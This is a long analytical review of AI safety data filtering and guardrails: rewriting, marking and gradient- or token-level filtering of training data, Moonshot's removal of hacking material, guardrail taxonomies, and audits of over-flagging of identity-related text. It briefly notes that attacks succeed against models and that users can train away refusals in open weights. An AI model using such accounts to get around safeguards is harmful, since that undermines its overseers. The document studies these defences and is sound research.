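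The team's own example gives some reason to doubt that rewriting preserves, as intended, the information that annotators fear deletion will destroy. The original page is a caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It mentions three victims, at least two of them Black, and says such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of "some people hanging from trees", and a parent explains that lynchings were often connected to racism. These opening exchanges omit the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and they add trees that the caption doesn't mention. A model trained on the new text may learn less about what happened in Duluth, even if it learns more about how to discuss lynching.

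The method also takes a lot of computation, since the team had to generate about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness because the model refuses some harmless requests, but its results for 300 such requests show no loss.

Marking leaves unsafe text in the training data and labels it with a control token, a special symbol that the developer adds to the model's vocabulary. Software inserts the token at random points in passages scored as unsafe, and never in safe text. The inserted tokens equal 5% of each unsafe passage's length. The model learns to predict the token just as it learns to predict words, so it becomes more likely to predict the token where text is turning harmful.

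The developer can use that expectation when the model writes. The software drafts several continuations at once and checks how likely the control token is to follow each one. It discards the half where the token is most likely, keeps the most probable of the rest, and repeats the process. This takes extra computation for every word. The marks also have to be added early. When Maini and colleagues added them only during instruction training, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the maths problems, compared with about 8% when the marks were there from the start.

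Mistakenly marking the drag-queen review would do less damage than deleting it, because the model would still learn about Sylvia Rivera and about friendly uses of "dyke". But it would also learn to associate both with danger. The software would then steer the model's writing away from them, so a group could become scarce in the output even though it remained in the training data.

Simpler marks have worked less consistently. Li and colleagues tested two earlier schemes that attach a toxicity score or a plain-language label to each training text and later prompt the model for non-toxic writing. They reduced toxicity on the prompts about minority groups from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. They barely helped on a second set of prompts, scoring 28.3 and 30.1, compared with 31.2 without marking. Both schemes made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

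### Selecting examples by their effect

Filters, rewriting and marks all depend on judging what a text contains. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated each example's effect on a model. Training on an example slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the gradient describes the direction and size of that change. Two examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, even if they look nothing alike.

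The team filtered Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 examples for teaching models to follow instructions. They used a small model to compute a compressed gradient for every example, which took about an hour on eight high-end processors. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety dataset. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, and trained other models on the rest. For comparison, they had a language model score Tulu 3 on Maini and colleagues' risk scale and removed the 20% with the worst scores.

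Attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against a Qwen model trained on all of Tulu 3. The language-model judge's filter barely changed this rate (47.3%), but the gradient filter reduced it to 37%. With no filter, the judge's filter and the gradient filter, the rates were 38%, 39% and 30% for a Llama model, and 48%, 46% and 41% for an Olmo model. Scores on general tests mostly held up.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. Tulu 3 is already very clean, so a judge that must remove a fifth of it will remove mostly harmless examples. It removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three sets of maths problems, which suggests that it had little basis for choosing what to remove. The judge might do better on raw web text.

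The gradient filter also removed harmless-looking examples, including maths solutions containing code error messages, simple coding tasks and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct examples may teach a model to comply at once, but they stress that they have not established this. They also used only one set of unsafe answers as their target.

Human labels can indicate whether a text would harm or offend its readers, but they are a poor guide to what the text will do to a model, which developers have to find out by experiment. Removing a batch of examples that included arithmetic problems about shopping trips made the models safer, although few people would call such problems harmful. Adding posts from 4chan made a model easier to correct. One weakness of removing a text because of its gradient score is that the writer gets no reason they could recognise or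 dispute.

### Filtering single tokens

Deletion can also target individual tokens instead of whole pages or sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) kept each document but filtered tokens within it, aiming to remove knowledge rather than tone. Models within their budget were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

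The researchers first needed labels for individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the training data, using a fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

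Rathi and Radford compared two ways to treat the medical tokens. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank symbol, so the model is never exposed to them.

They calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medical text. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, it needed about 1/7,000 as much as a model trained with medical tokens removed, and about 1/30 as much as one trained with whole documents removed. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

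The filtering was also hard to reverse. Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of its parameters, can try to undo the filtering by training the model on medical text. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

After training in refusal, the models with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many others, although the toxicity results might suggest they would be bad at recognising such questions. Rathi and Radford argue convincingly that these models only have to distinguish words they have trained on from words they have not. Toxic text consists largely of ordinary words, so a model filtered for toxicity has no such clue. The clue is crude even for medicine, as the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

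Without refusal training, a filtered model still answers medical questions, but badly. One such model listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A developer who removes a subject from the training data therefore has to teach the model to decline questions about it.

Rathi and Radford did not try their method on slurs. Loss masking in the drag-queen review would let the model process "dyke" in a friendly context without training it to generate the word, and the model would still learn from the rest of the sentence.

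### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI deleted knowledge that could do serious damage, removing hacking data before it released the model's weights. Once weights are public, users can run the model without a guardrail and train away its refusals. In tests by US and British government institutes, published by the US standards agency NIST, the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software.

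InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, says Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from a model's training text and from the exercises in which it learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. Moonshot says the model kept its general coding skills.

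Deletion doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. According to InternetUA, Moonshot says the model still outperforms the previous version at hacking. A model that is good at programming can perhaps work out much of what was deleted.

Even so, the case for deletion is stronger here than for toxic text. A cyberattack harms people in a way that an offensive sentence usually does not, and a developer can't recall published weights if a later safeguard fails. The deleted material is about software, so removing it doesn't leave any social group less represented in the data. Deletion mainly hurts people who defend computer systems. According to InternetUA, Moonshot itself argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, and a model that is worse at finding flaws will be less useful for that.

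## How guardrails judge prompts and outputs

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can leave dangerous or offensive material in the training data and instead place a guardrail between the model and its users. The guardrail takes in a prompt or draft answer, along with a harm taxonomy, and outputs a label, a probability or both.

Many guardrails are themselves language models. The documentation page *Llama Guard* describes how one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, works. Software inserts the user's prompt, and the chatbot's answer if there is one, into a template that lists the categories of harm. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories that apply. In an example from Ollama's *llama-guard3*, a user asks how to adopt a llama and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model writes "unsafe" and S2, the code for non-violent crimes.

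To produce its one-word verdict, the guardrail's language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains how to use the probability of the first token as an "unsafe" score. The developer then picks a threshold, as with a toxicity classifier. A single score covers every category, so moving the threshold can't make the guardrail strict about weapons but lenient about insults. To do that, the developer would have to change the list of categories.

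Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a guardrail that needs the whole answer may finish checking it after the user has read most of it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Alibaba's guardrail that checks each token as it appears and can stop an answer partway. This version is slightly less accurate than the one that waits for the full text.

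### Three lists of harms

The three guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited are Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and each divides up harm differently.

Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories. Thirteen come from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, and the last covers the abuse of tools that run code. Many cover crimes or possible grounds for a lawsuit, such as defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The categories also include "hate" and "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice.

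MD-Judge is part of *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a collection of 21,000 questions for testing the safety of language models. The benchmark's taxonomy has 66 categories, grouped into 16 tasks and then into six domains. One domain, "representation and toxicity harms", treats unfair representation, toxic content and adult content separately.

Qwen3Guard has nine categories. One applies only to prompts and covers attempts to override the model's instructions. The "unethical acts" category covers stereotypes, discrimination, hate speech, insults, threats and offensive language.

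Guardrail taxonomies differ in how they classify a chatbot's polite stereotype about a group. MD-Judge's has a dedicated category for it. Qwen3Guard's puts it in the same category as swearing at a stranger, so a developer can't tell from the label whether the problem is representational harm or offence. The nearest category in Llama Guard 3 is hate, which may not cover a polite stereotype.

Developers show no sign of settling on one list of categories. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has 23, although NVIDIA built it on one of Meta's models. The lists contain only reasons to block content, so a guardrail can label a caption about a lynching as violent but has no label for history that people should be able to read.

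### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's developers didn't create its third verdict, "controversial", by finding texts that people disagreed about, although the label looks like an attempt to deal with human disagreement.

The developers started with about 1.19 million examples labelled safe or unsafe, many of them by earlier Qwen models, and split them in half. On each half they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one model stricter than the other. They then ran both models on the other half. If one model labelled a text safe and the other labelled it unsafe, the developers relabelled it "controversial".

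The label therefore marks texts close to the line between safe and unsafe, where changing the mix of training data can change the verdict. People may well disagree about many of these texts, but the developers don't report testing this. Both models could also classify a reclaimed slur as "unsafe" even if human readers disagreed sharply about it.

A developer who uses Qwen3Guard can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on who labelled the test prompts. The technical report gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe texts caught. A perfect guardrail scores 100. On a set of prompts called Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, ToxicChat, whose labellers evidently tolerated more, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode.

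The report's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts takes the better mode's score on each of seven test sets. Using either mode alone gives an average of about 86, close to those of two older guardrails, WildGuard (85.8) and PolyGuard (87.0). The third label makes the guardrail more adaptable only if the developer already knows how strict to be.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is an older kind of system, a classifier that returns scores for a fixed set of attributes. Jigsaw launched it to help websites run less toxic comment sections. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

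It is about to close. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and February 2026 as the cut-off for requesting access or larger quotas. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another system. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people want a separate tool for this one job.

Language models are taking over that job. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply recommends a plugin that uses a language model to sort posts and that each community can adapt to its needs. A forum owner replied that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for this, and was told that newer versions were available.

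As that exchange shows, the main advantage of the change is that a community can have its own rules, and the main disadvantage is that its moderation will shift each time it changes models. Researchers also lose a common scale. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output with Perspective API, and Stranisci and Hardmeier included it in their comparison of filters. From January, nobody will be able to use the public service to score new text for comparison with those studies.

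### Five commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective API, which was still handling heavy traffic, alongside services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Between March and August 2024 they sent the five services more than five million queries, using four public datasets of texts already labelled as hateful or harmless. Two contain mostly open hostility, and the other two concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats, as in a sentence that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

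The table gives the error rates on one dataset of each kind. HateXplain consists of short, mostly explicit posts, and ToxiGen consists of mostly implicit statements, mainly written by machines.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless text flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Cloud | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
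| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful. Half the sample was hateful, so the two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. A miss rate of about 54% would match that accuracy. Even so, every service flagged a lot of harmless text on HateXplain, and most missed a lot of hate on ToxiGen.

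Perspective API missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, partly because of where the threshold was set. It scored a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so it could often tell the two apart, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask the companies to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

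Changing the threshold will not fix the services' reliance on particular words. The team took pairs of sentences that differed only in an identity term and compared their scores. Replacing the term for the majority group with "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was much smaller for most other groups, and terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than the terms for white people.

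The training data may explain this. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms from this test were labeled as hate, and a classifier trained on such data will tend to treat the terms as evidence of hate. Qwen3Guard's developers addressed a similar problem by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the model would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. Training on pairs of hostile and friendly sentences about gay people might likewise keep a classifier from treating "gay" as a sign of hate.

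Hartmann and colleagues also read roughly 2,000 of the services' mistakes. Counter-speech (replies that challenge hate, often by repeating it) made up 6% to 9% of the harmless texts flagged, depending on the service. Neutral sentences that contained an identity term made up 6% (Perspective API) to 27% (Microsoft). Reclaimed slurs, including "dyke" and "queer", made up as much as 10%, so these services could also flag the drag-queen review. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the hateful texts the services missed.

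These are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't show how much of all counter-speech a service would block. Some of the mistakes also came from mislabeled texts. The researchers thought that 2% to 13% of the texts labeled harmless were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of those labeled hateful were not. The companies may also have improved their services since 2024.

Modern guardrails can wrongly apply labels other than hate. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested one traditional moderation service and four aimed at generative AI. They found that the services wrongly flagged identity-related speech more often than other speech, and that the reasons for the flags followed stereotypes about each group. Content about disability was more likely to be flagged for self-harm or health, and content about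 non-Christian religions for violence or hate. A longer taxonomy gives a guardrail more ways to make this sort of mistake, since it can mislabel a story about using a wheelchair as self-harm only if it has a self-harm label.

### Therapy transcripts

People in therapy talk about suicide, abuse and rage, all of which appear in guardrails' taxonomies. If guardrails respond to the subject rather than to what someone says about it, they would probably flag a lot of ordinary therapy. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, tested this on 258 counselling transcripts, 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality. They ran OpenAI's moderation service, Google's ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 five times each on every transcript because verdicts can vary between runs, though few did.

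OpenAI's service flagged 2% of the material and ShieldGemma 1%, so the subject matter rarely triggered either one. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice". Counsellors give such advice as part of their work, and Llama Guard's taxonomy counts it as unsafe, so the gap between the systems mostly reflected a difference in policy. Kim and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving each system the others' category definitions, but this did not produce useful results. OpenAI's service, for example, kept using its own fixed categories.

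The systems were poor at finding replies in which the therapist was harmful, dismissive or aggressive. OpenAI's service caught 9% of them, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard's figure looks respectable until one works out how many harmless replies it flagged. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful replies caught and the share *p* of harmless replies passed:

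0.509 = (0.343 + p) / 2

p ≈ 0.675

Llama Guard therefore flagged about 33% of the harmless replies and 34% of the harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Kim and colleagues also trained a small model to find harmful replies. It caught 51% of them but, by the same calculation, flagged 35% of the harmless ones.

The general guardrails were at a disadvantage in this test because none of them has a category for bad counselling. A therapist who dismisses a client's grief, for example, breaks no rule about hate, violence or sex. The results are a good reason not to rely on these guardrails to supervise a therapy chatbot, but they are weak evidence of how well the guardrails detect the harms they have categories for.

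### Agreement among automated judges

If two guardrails classify the same sentence differently, what users can read depends on which one a company chose. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems: Perspective API, two other moderation services and four general-purpose language models. They concluded that the choice of system determines what counts as hate speech. Their test sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or personal interests. Developers have probably spent more effort on the first three.

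The disagreement can be much worse when the subject is advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (May 2026) had GPT-4o mini answer two sets of questions. The first set had 300 questions, which asked for automated decisions, such as whether to hire someone, or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The second had 56, about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. Six language models then judged whether each answer was safe. The team measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but can handle more than two judges.

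Pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time on English answers about violence and crime, with an alpha of 0.60. They agreed 74% of the time on the advice and decisions, but alpha was −0.04, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Much of this disagreement could come from one judge with a different policy rather than from guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, a position close to the one in Llama Guard's taxonomy. The other judges mostly accepted the answers. If five judges had accepted everything and the sixth had rejected four fifths of the answers, pairs of judges would have agreed about 73% of the time, close to the actual figure.

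Some of the differences in judgment between languages were inconsistencies. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but judged the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts about the 2024 US presidential election, seems to point the other way. In the study, six language models labeled nearly 100,000 posts from X, and 34 crowdworkers labeled a sample of 1,000. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa. The first two columns give averages over pairs, and the last compares the majority verdict of three models with that of three people.

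| Category | Among models | Among people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

For a fifth category, sensationalism, the models again agreed with one another more than the people did (0.60 against 0.23), but the paper gives contradictory figures for how much the models agreed with the people.

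The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The alpha of 0.60 for violence and crime is in the same range as the election study's figures for models. Agreement was near zero only on the advice questions, where the judges had no common standard for what "safe" meant. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same written definition of each category. They also compared the models with people, who agreed with one another even less than the models did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human judges, and people might have disagreed just as much about whether a chatbot should estimate someone's credit score.

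The choice of models probably also matters. Wang and colleagues used two models from each of three developers, but none from Anthropic, whose model differed from the rest in the other study. Models that learned from similar data may also make similar mistakes. On hate speech, the models agreed with one another more than with people, so a panel of models can be nearly unanimous and still differ from the human majority. Developers who use several models as a jury should not count each extra vote as independent evidence.

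Automated judges come close to human judgment when the material is extreme. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (March 2026) asked chatbots to translate, summarise or otherwise work on harmful texts. Two doctoral researchers labelled 600 of the responses as harmful or not. They agreed closely (an alpha of 0.89), and OpenAI's moderation service matched their final labels 81% of the time. Llama Guard 2 and 3 did about as well, while Perspective API and the first Llama Guard scored below 73%.

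OpenAI's service got nearly one response in five wrong, even though this test was easier than most moderation. The material included targeted harassment, encouragement of self-harm and graphic violence, and the researchers found fewer than 1% of the responses ambiguous. Such text usually contains obvious signs of harm, breaks almost any policy and would be harmful whoever wrote it. Chu and colleagues had also used OpenAI's service to choose the harmful source texts, which may have biased the test in its favour.

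The few ambiguous responses included statements telling someone to go back to a particular region. Whether that is abuse depends on who is speaking to whom, and the two researchers agreed to label such cases harmless.

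## How often people would keep what the systems flag

Filters and guardrails can give matching results and still remove text that people would keep. For their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran sentences through four pretraining filters and three guardrails, then asked two people to judge the sentences. The two people would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

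### The audit's design

The researchers started with 102,727 English pages from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They matched people's names to Wikidata, as in the earlier benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier, but also searched for words that name genders and nationalities, so the audit covers both well-known individuals and groups.

Three of the four filters come from that benchmark: the C4 blocklist, the HateBase slur list and Dolma's FastText classifier. The fourth, HateBERT, is a language model that its developers trained further on posts from communities Reddit had banned for abuse. Together, the filters flagged 72,659 sentences. The team also took 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same pages, and ran Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard on both sets.

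The team picked 500 sentences for people to judge, deliberately over-representing cases where filters and guardrails disagreed. Two linguistics interns, a man and a woman, judged each sentence independently.

Dolma's classifier flagged the sentence about scraping a wart, and Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial", under unethical acts. The team's main comparisons treat that label as unsafe, so the sentence counts as a disagreement between annotators and both the filter and the guardrail, although Qwen3Guard's loose mode would have allowed it. The disagreement over an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" is clearer. All three guardrails labelled it unsafe, but annotators recommended keeping it.

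### Combining two people's answers

The retention rates are based on a single "pooled" verdict for each sentence, but the paper doesn't explain how the two answers were combined. The rule matters because the annotators disagreed about 75 of the 500 sentences.

The annotators' level of agreement implies that both would keep about 76% of the sample and at least one would keep about 91%. The published rates of 88.5% and 91.3% are close to the higher figure, so the team probably counted a sentence as kept unless both annotators would remove it. This inference is based on the whole sample, and the flagged sentences may differ. Still, if a developer removed every sentence that either annotator objected to, the retention rate would probably be closer to 75% than 90%.

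If the inference is right, the annotators would keep flagged sentences about as often as they would keep sentences in the sample as a whole, so a flag was almost no help in predicting which sentences they would remove. The retention rate for unflagged sentences would show whether this is true, but the paper doesn't give it. Almost any system will also look uninformative on a sample chosen for disagreement.

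### Agreement between the systems

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well across the full set of sentences, with a kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard agreed much less with either (0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard). MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard both agreed more with the C4 blocklist, an old list of rude words, than with Llama Guard (0.498 for MD-Judge and 0.504 for Qwen3Guard). The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

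Stranisci and colleagues infer that guardrail decisions are tied to particular words. They may be right, but the overlap between what the blocklist flags and what the guardrails flag doesn't show this on its own, because most words on the list are sexual and all three guardrails have categories for sexual content. A guardrail that classified every sentence correctly would still flag many of the same sentences as the list. A better test would compare how often the guardrails flag innocent uses of listed words, such as Dick as a man's name, with how often they flag sexual sentences that contain no listed word.

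The team also used the guardrails to look for harm that the filters had missed. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. Llama Guard's unsafe labels mostly concerned intellectual property (34.7%) or privacy (33.9%). Qwen3Guard's were spread more evenly across non-violent crime (24.0%), politics (22.8%), sex (19.7%) and conduct that it classed as unethical (17.1%).

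Much of this is unsurprising, since slur lists aren't designed to detect breaches of copyright. MD-Judge's verdicts are more relevant because three quarters of them, covering 2,948 sentences, fell under representation and toxicity, which HateBase, HateBERT and Dolma's classifier are meant to catch.

No person checked whether the 2,948 sentences that the guardrails flagged and the filters missed were harmful. Most may not be, since the audit found that people would keep 91.3% of what guardrails flag. At that rate, people would want only about 250 of the 2,948 removed. The true number could be a good deal higher, because the rate comes from an unrepresentative sample. Still, the audit can't use the guardrails as its standard of harm in one half and conclude that they are usually wrong in the other.

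### Whose mentions the systems flag

The team compared identity groups using the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The table gives the percentage of each group's sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| HateBase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
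| FastText (Dolma) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, particularly transgender people, women and Central Americans. The blocklist and the three guardrails flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, but HateBase and Dolma's classifier flagged them slightly less often, and HateBERT hardly flagged anything. The same four systems also flagged mentions of women much more often than mentions of men, while the rest showed small gaps or none. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions (18.9% and 23.8%) less often than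 mentions of men, though the paper's text describes the guardrails as more sensitive to non-binary mentions.

Even the narrower pattern is hard to interpret, because the comparison was supposed to include only sentences that had already been flagged. Suppose a blocklist flags 50 of 1,000 sentences that mention transgender people and 50 of 1,000 that mention cisgender people, while a slur list flags 10 of the first group and 50 of the second, with no overlap. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist flagged 50 of the 60 transgender ones (83%) but only 50 of the 100 cisgender ones (50%). It looks biased against transgender people, even though it flags both groups at the same rate, only because the slur list flags so few of the transgender sentences. HateBase did flag transgender mentions less often, since it contains little vocabulary about transgender people, so this could explain some of the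 real gap.

The selection may also affect what the guardrails flag. If most of the transgender sentences got into the set through a list of sexual words, they will be more sexual than the cisgender sentences, and a guardrail with a category for sexual content will flag more of them. Flag rates by group for the 257,210 unflagged sentences would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

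The figures are also inconsistent. If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for a group must add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions but only 77.3% for cisgender ones. Either some of these rates are wrong or the cisgender group includes unflagged sentences. If it does include them, and no two filters flagged the same sentence, the blocklist's rate among flagged cisgender mentions would be about 63%, and its gap with transgender mentions would fall from 28 points to 14. The guardrails' gaps would also shrink, since guardrails seldom flag anything the filters pass. The sentence counts don't add up either, since the flagged and unflagged sets total 329,869 but the paper gives 308,308 for the combined set.

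### The mention and the page

A word such as "transgender" appears in news reports, memoirs and pornographic sites. The audit counts a flag on a sentence from any of these sources as a flag on a transgender mention, so it cannot show whether the identity or the rest of the sentence triggered the flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark had already suggested that the kind of page matters, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed.

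Central America is probably the clearest case. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of its mentions, compared with 26.2% for other regions, and the blocklist and Qwen3Guard each flagged about 99%. A word list and two unrelated language models all flagged nearly everything, most likely because the sentences are nearly alike. They may be advertisements from a few sex sites that use a nationality as a label. The audit describes no step for removing duplicate pages, and its confidence intervals for these rates treat each sentence as separate evidence, so a hundred copies of one advertisement would count a hundred times.

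Researchers can isolate the effect of identity by changing only the group named in a sentence. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. They filled in 421 sentence templates for each of seven groups and asked four language models whether each sentence was hateful.

Before this control, one of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, seemed biased. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical sentences, the gap between Black people and other groups fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of its 13 false flags on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. For women, the larger problem was that two models missed hateful statements about them more often than the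 same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

Wang and Song tested none of the systems in the audit, and their short invented sentences are simpler than web text. Hartmann and colleagues' earlier test of five commercial services also swapped identity terms, and the word "gay" alone raised scores considerably. So systems can react to an identity term itself, but the audit cannot measure how much of the gaps it found comes from this.

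The gaps can still do harm. If a filter deletes most sentences that mention transgender people because so many come from pornographic sites, the model loses that material. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the classifier is reacting to the word "transgender", a developer could retrain it on friendly uses of the word. If the pages are the cause, the developer would do more good by finding and adding better pages about transgender people.

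### Web sentences as user messages

The guardrail results are also weaker because the team submitted each web sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard checks user messages for potentially harmful topics or attempts to draw out an unsafe answer, and checks a chatbot's answers for harmful information or advice. A sentence that merely brings up a risky subject could therefore be flagged as a user message but not as an answer.

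MD-Judge is even further from its usual task. Its developers trained it on question-answer pairs, according to *SALAD-Bench*, but a sentence from a web page comes on its own. The guardrails might have produced different results if the team had presented the sentences as a chatbot's replies.

This matters for the paper's claim that filters remove mentions of marginalised groups before training and guardrails then suppress them during use. The team did not train a model on filtered text or check any model's output. It showed that two kinds of system flag some of the same web sentences, which makes loss at both stages plausible but doesn't measure how much occurs.

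### How the choice of sentences changes the rate

The most serious limit on the 88.5% and 91.3% is the choice of the 500 sentences. A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose people would keep 95% of the sentences that only one system flags and 50% of those that several flag. If 60% of a sample has a single flag and 40% has several, they will keep 77% of it:

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50% = 77%

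If a researcher favours disagreement and draws 90% of the sample from sentences with a single flag, the same people, judging by the same standards, will keep 90.5%:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.5%

The audit's sample favors sentences that fewer systems flagged, so its retention rates are probably higher than those for a random sample of flagged sentences. This assumes that people are more likely to want a sentence removed when several systems have flagged it, which is reasonable, but the audit doesn't test it. If the assumption is false, the bias could be small or even reversed.

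The standard solution takes little work. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that labelling a random sample of flagged content is enough to estimate how much of it was flagged correctly. A researcher who has sampled some kinds of content more heavily can still get an unbiased estimate by working out the rate for each kind and weighting it by how common that kind is. Stranisci and colleagues already have every system's output for about 300,000 sentences, so they could probably reweight their results without more annotation.

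Even without reweighting, the audit shows that these systems flag a lot of text that careful readers would keep. When the annotators' answers are combined in the less favourable way, they would still keep about three quarters of the sample. If filters flagged just 250 of the 500 sentences, sampling error would move the 88.5% by only about four points in either direction.

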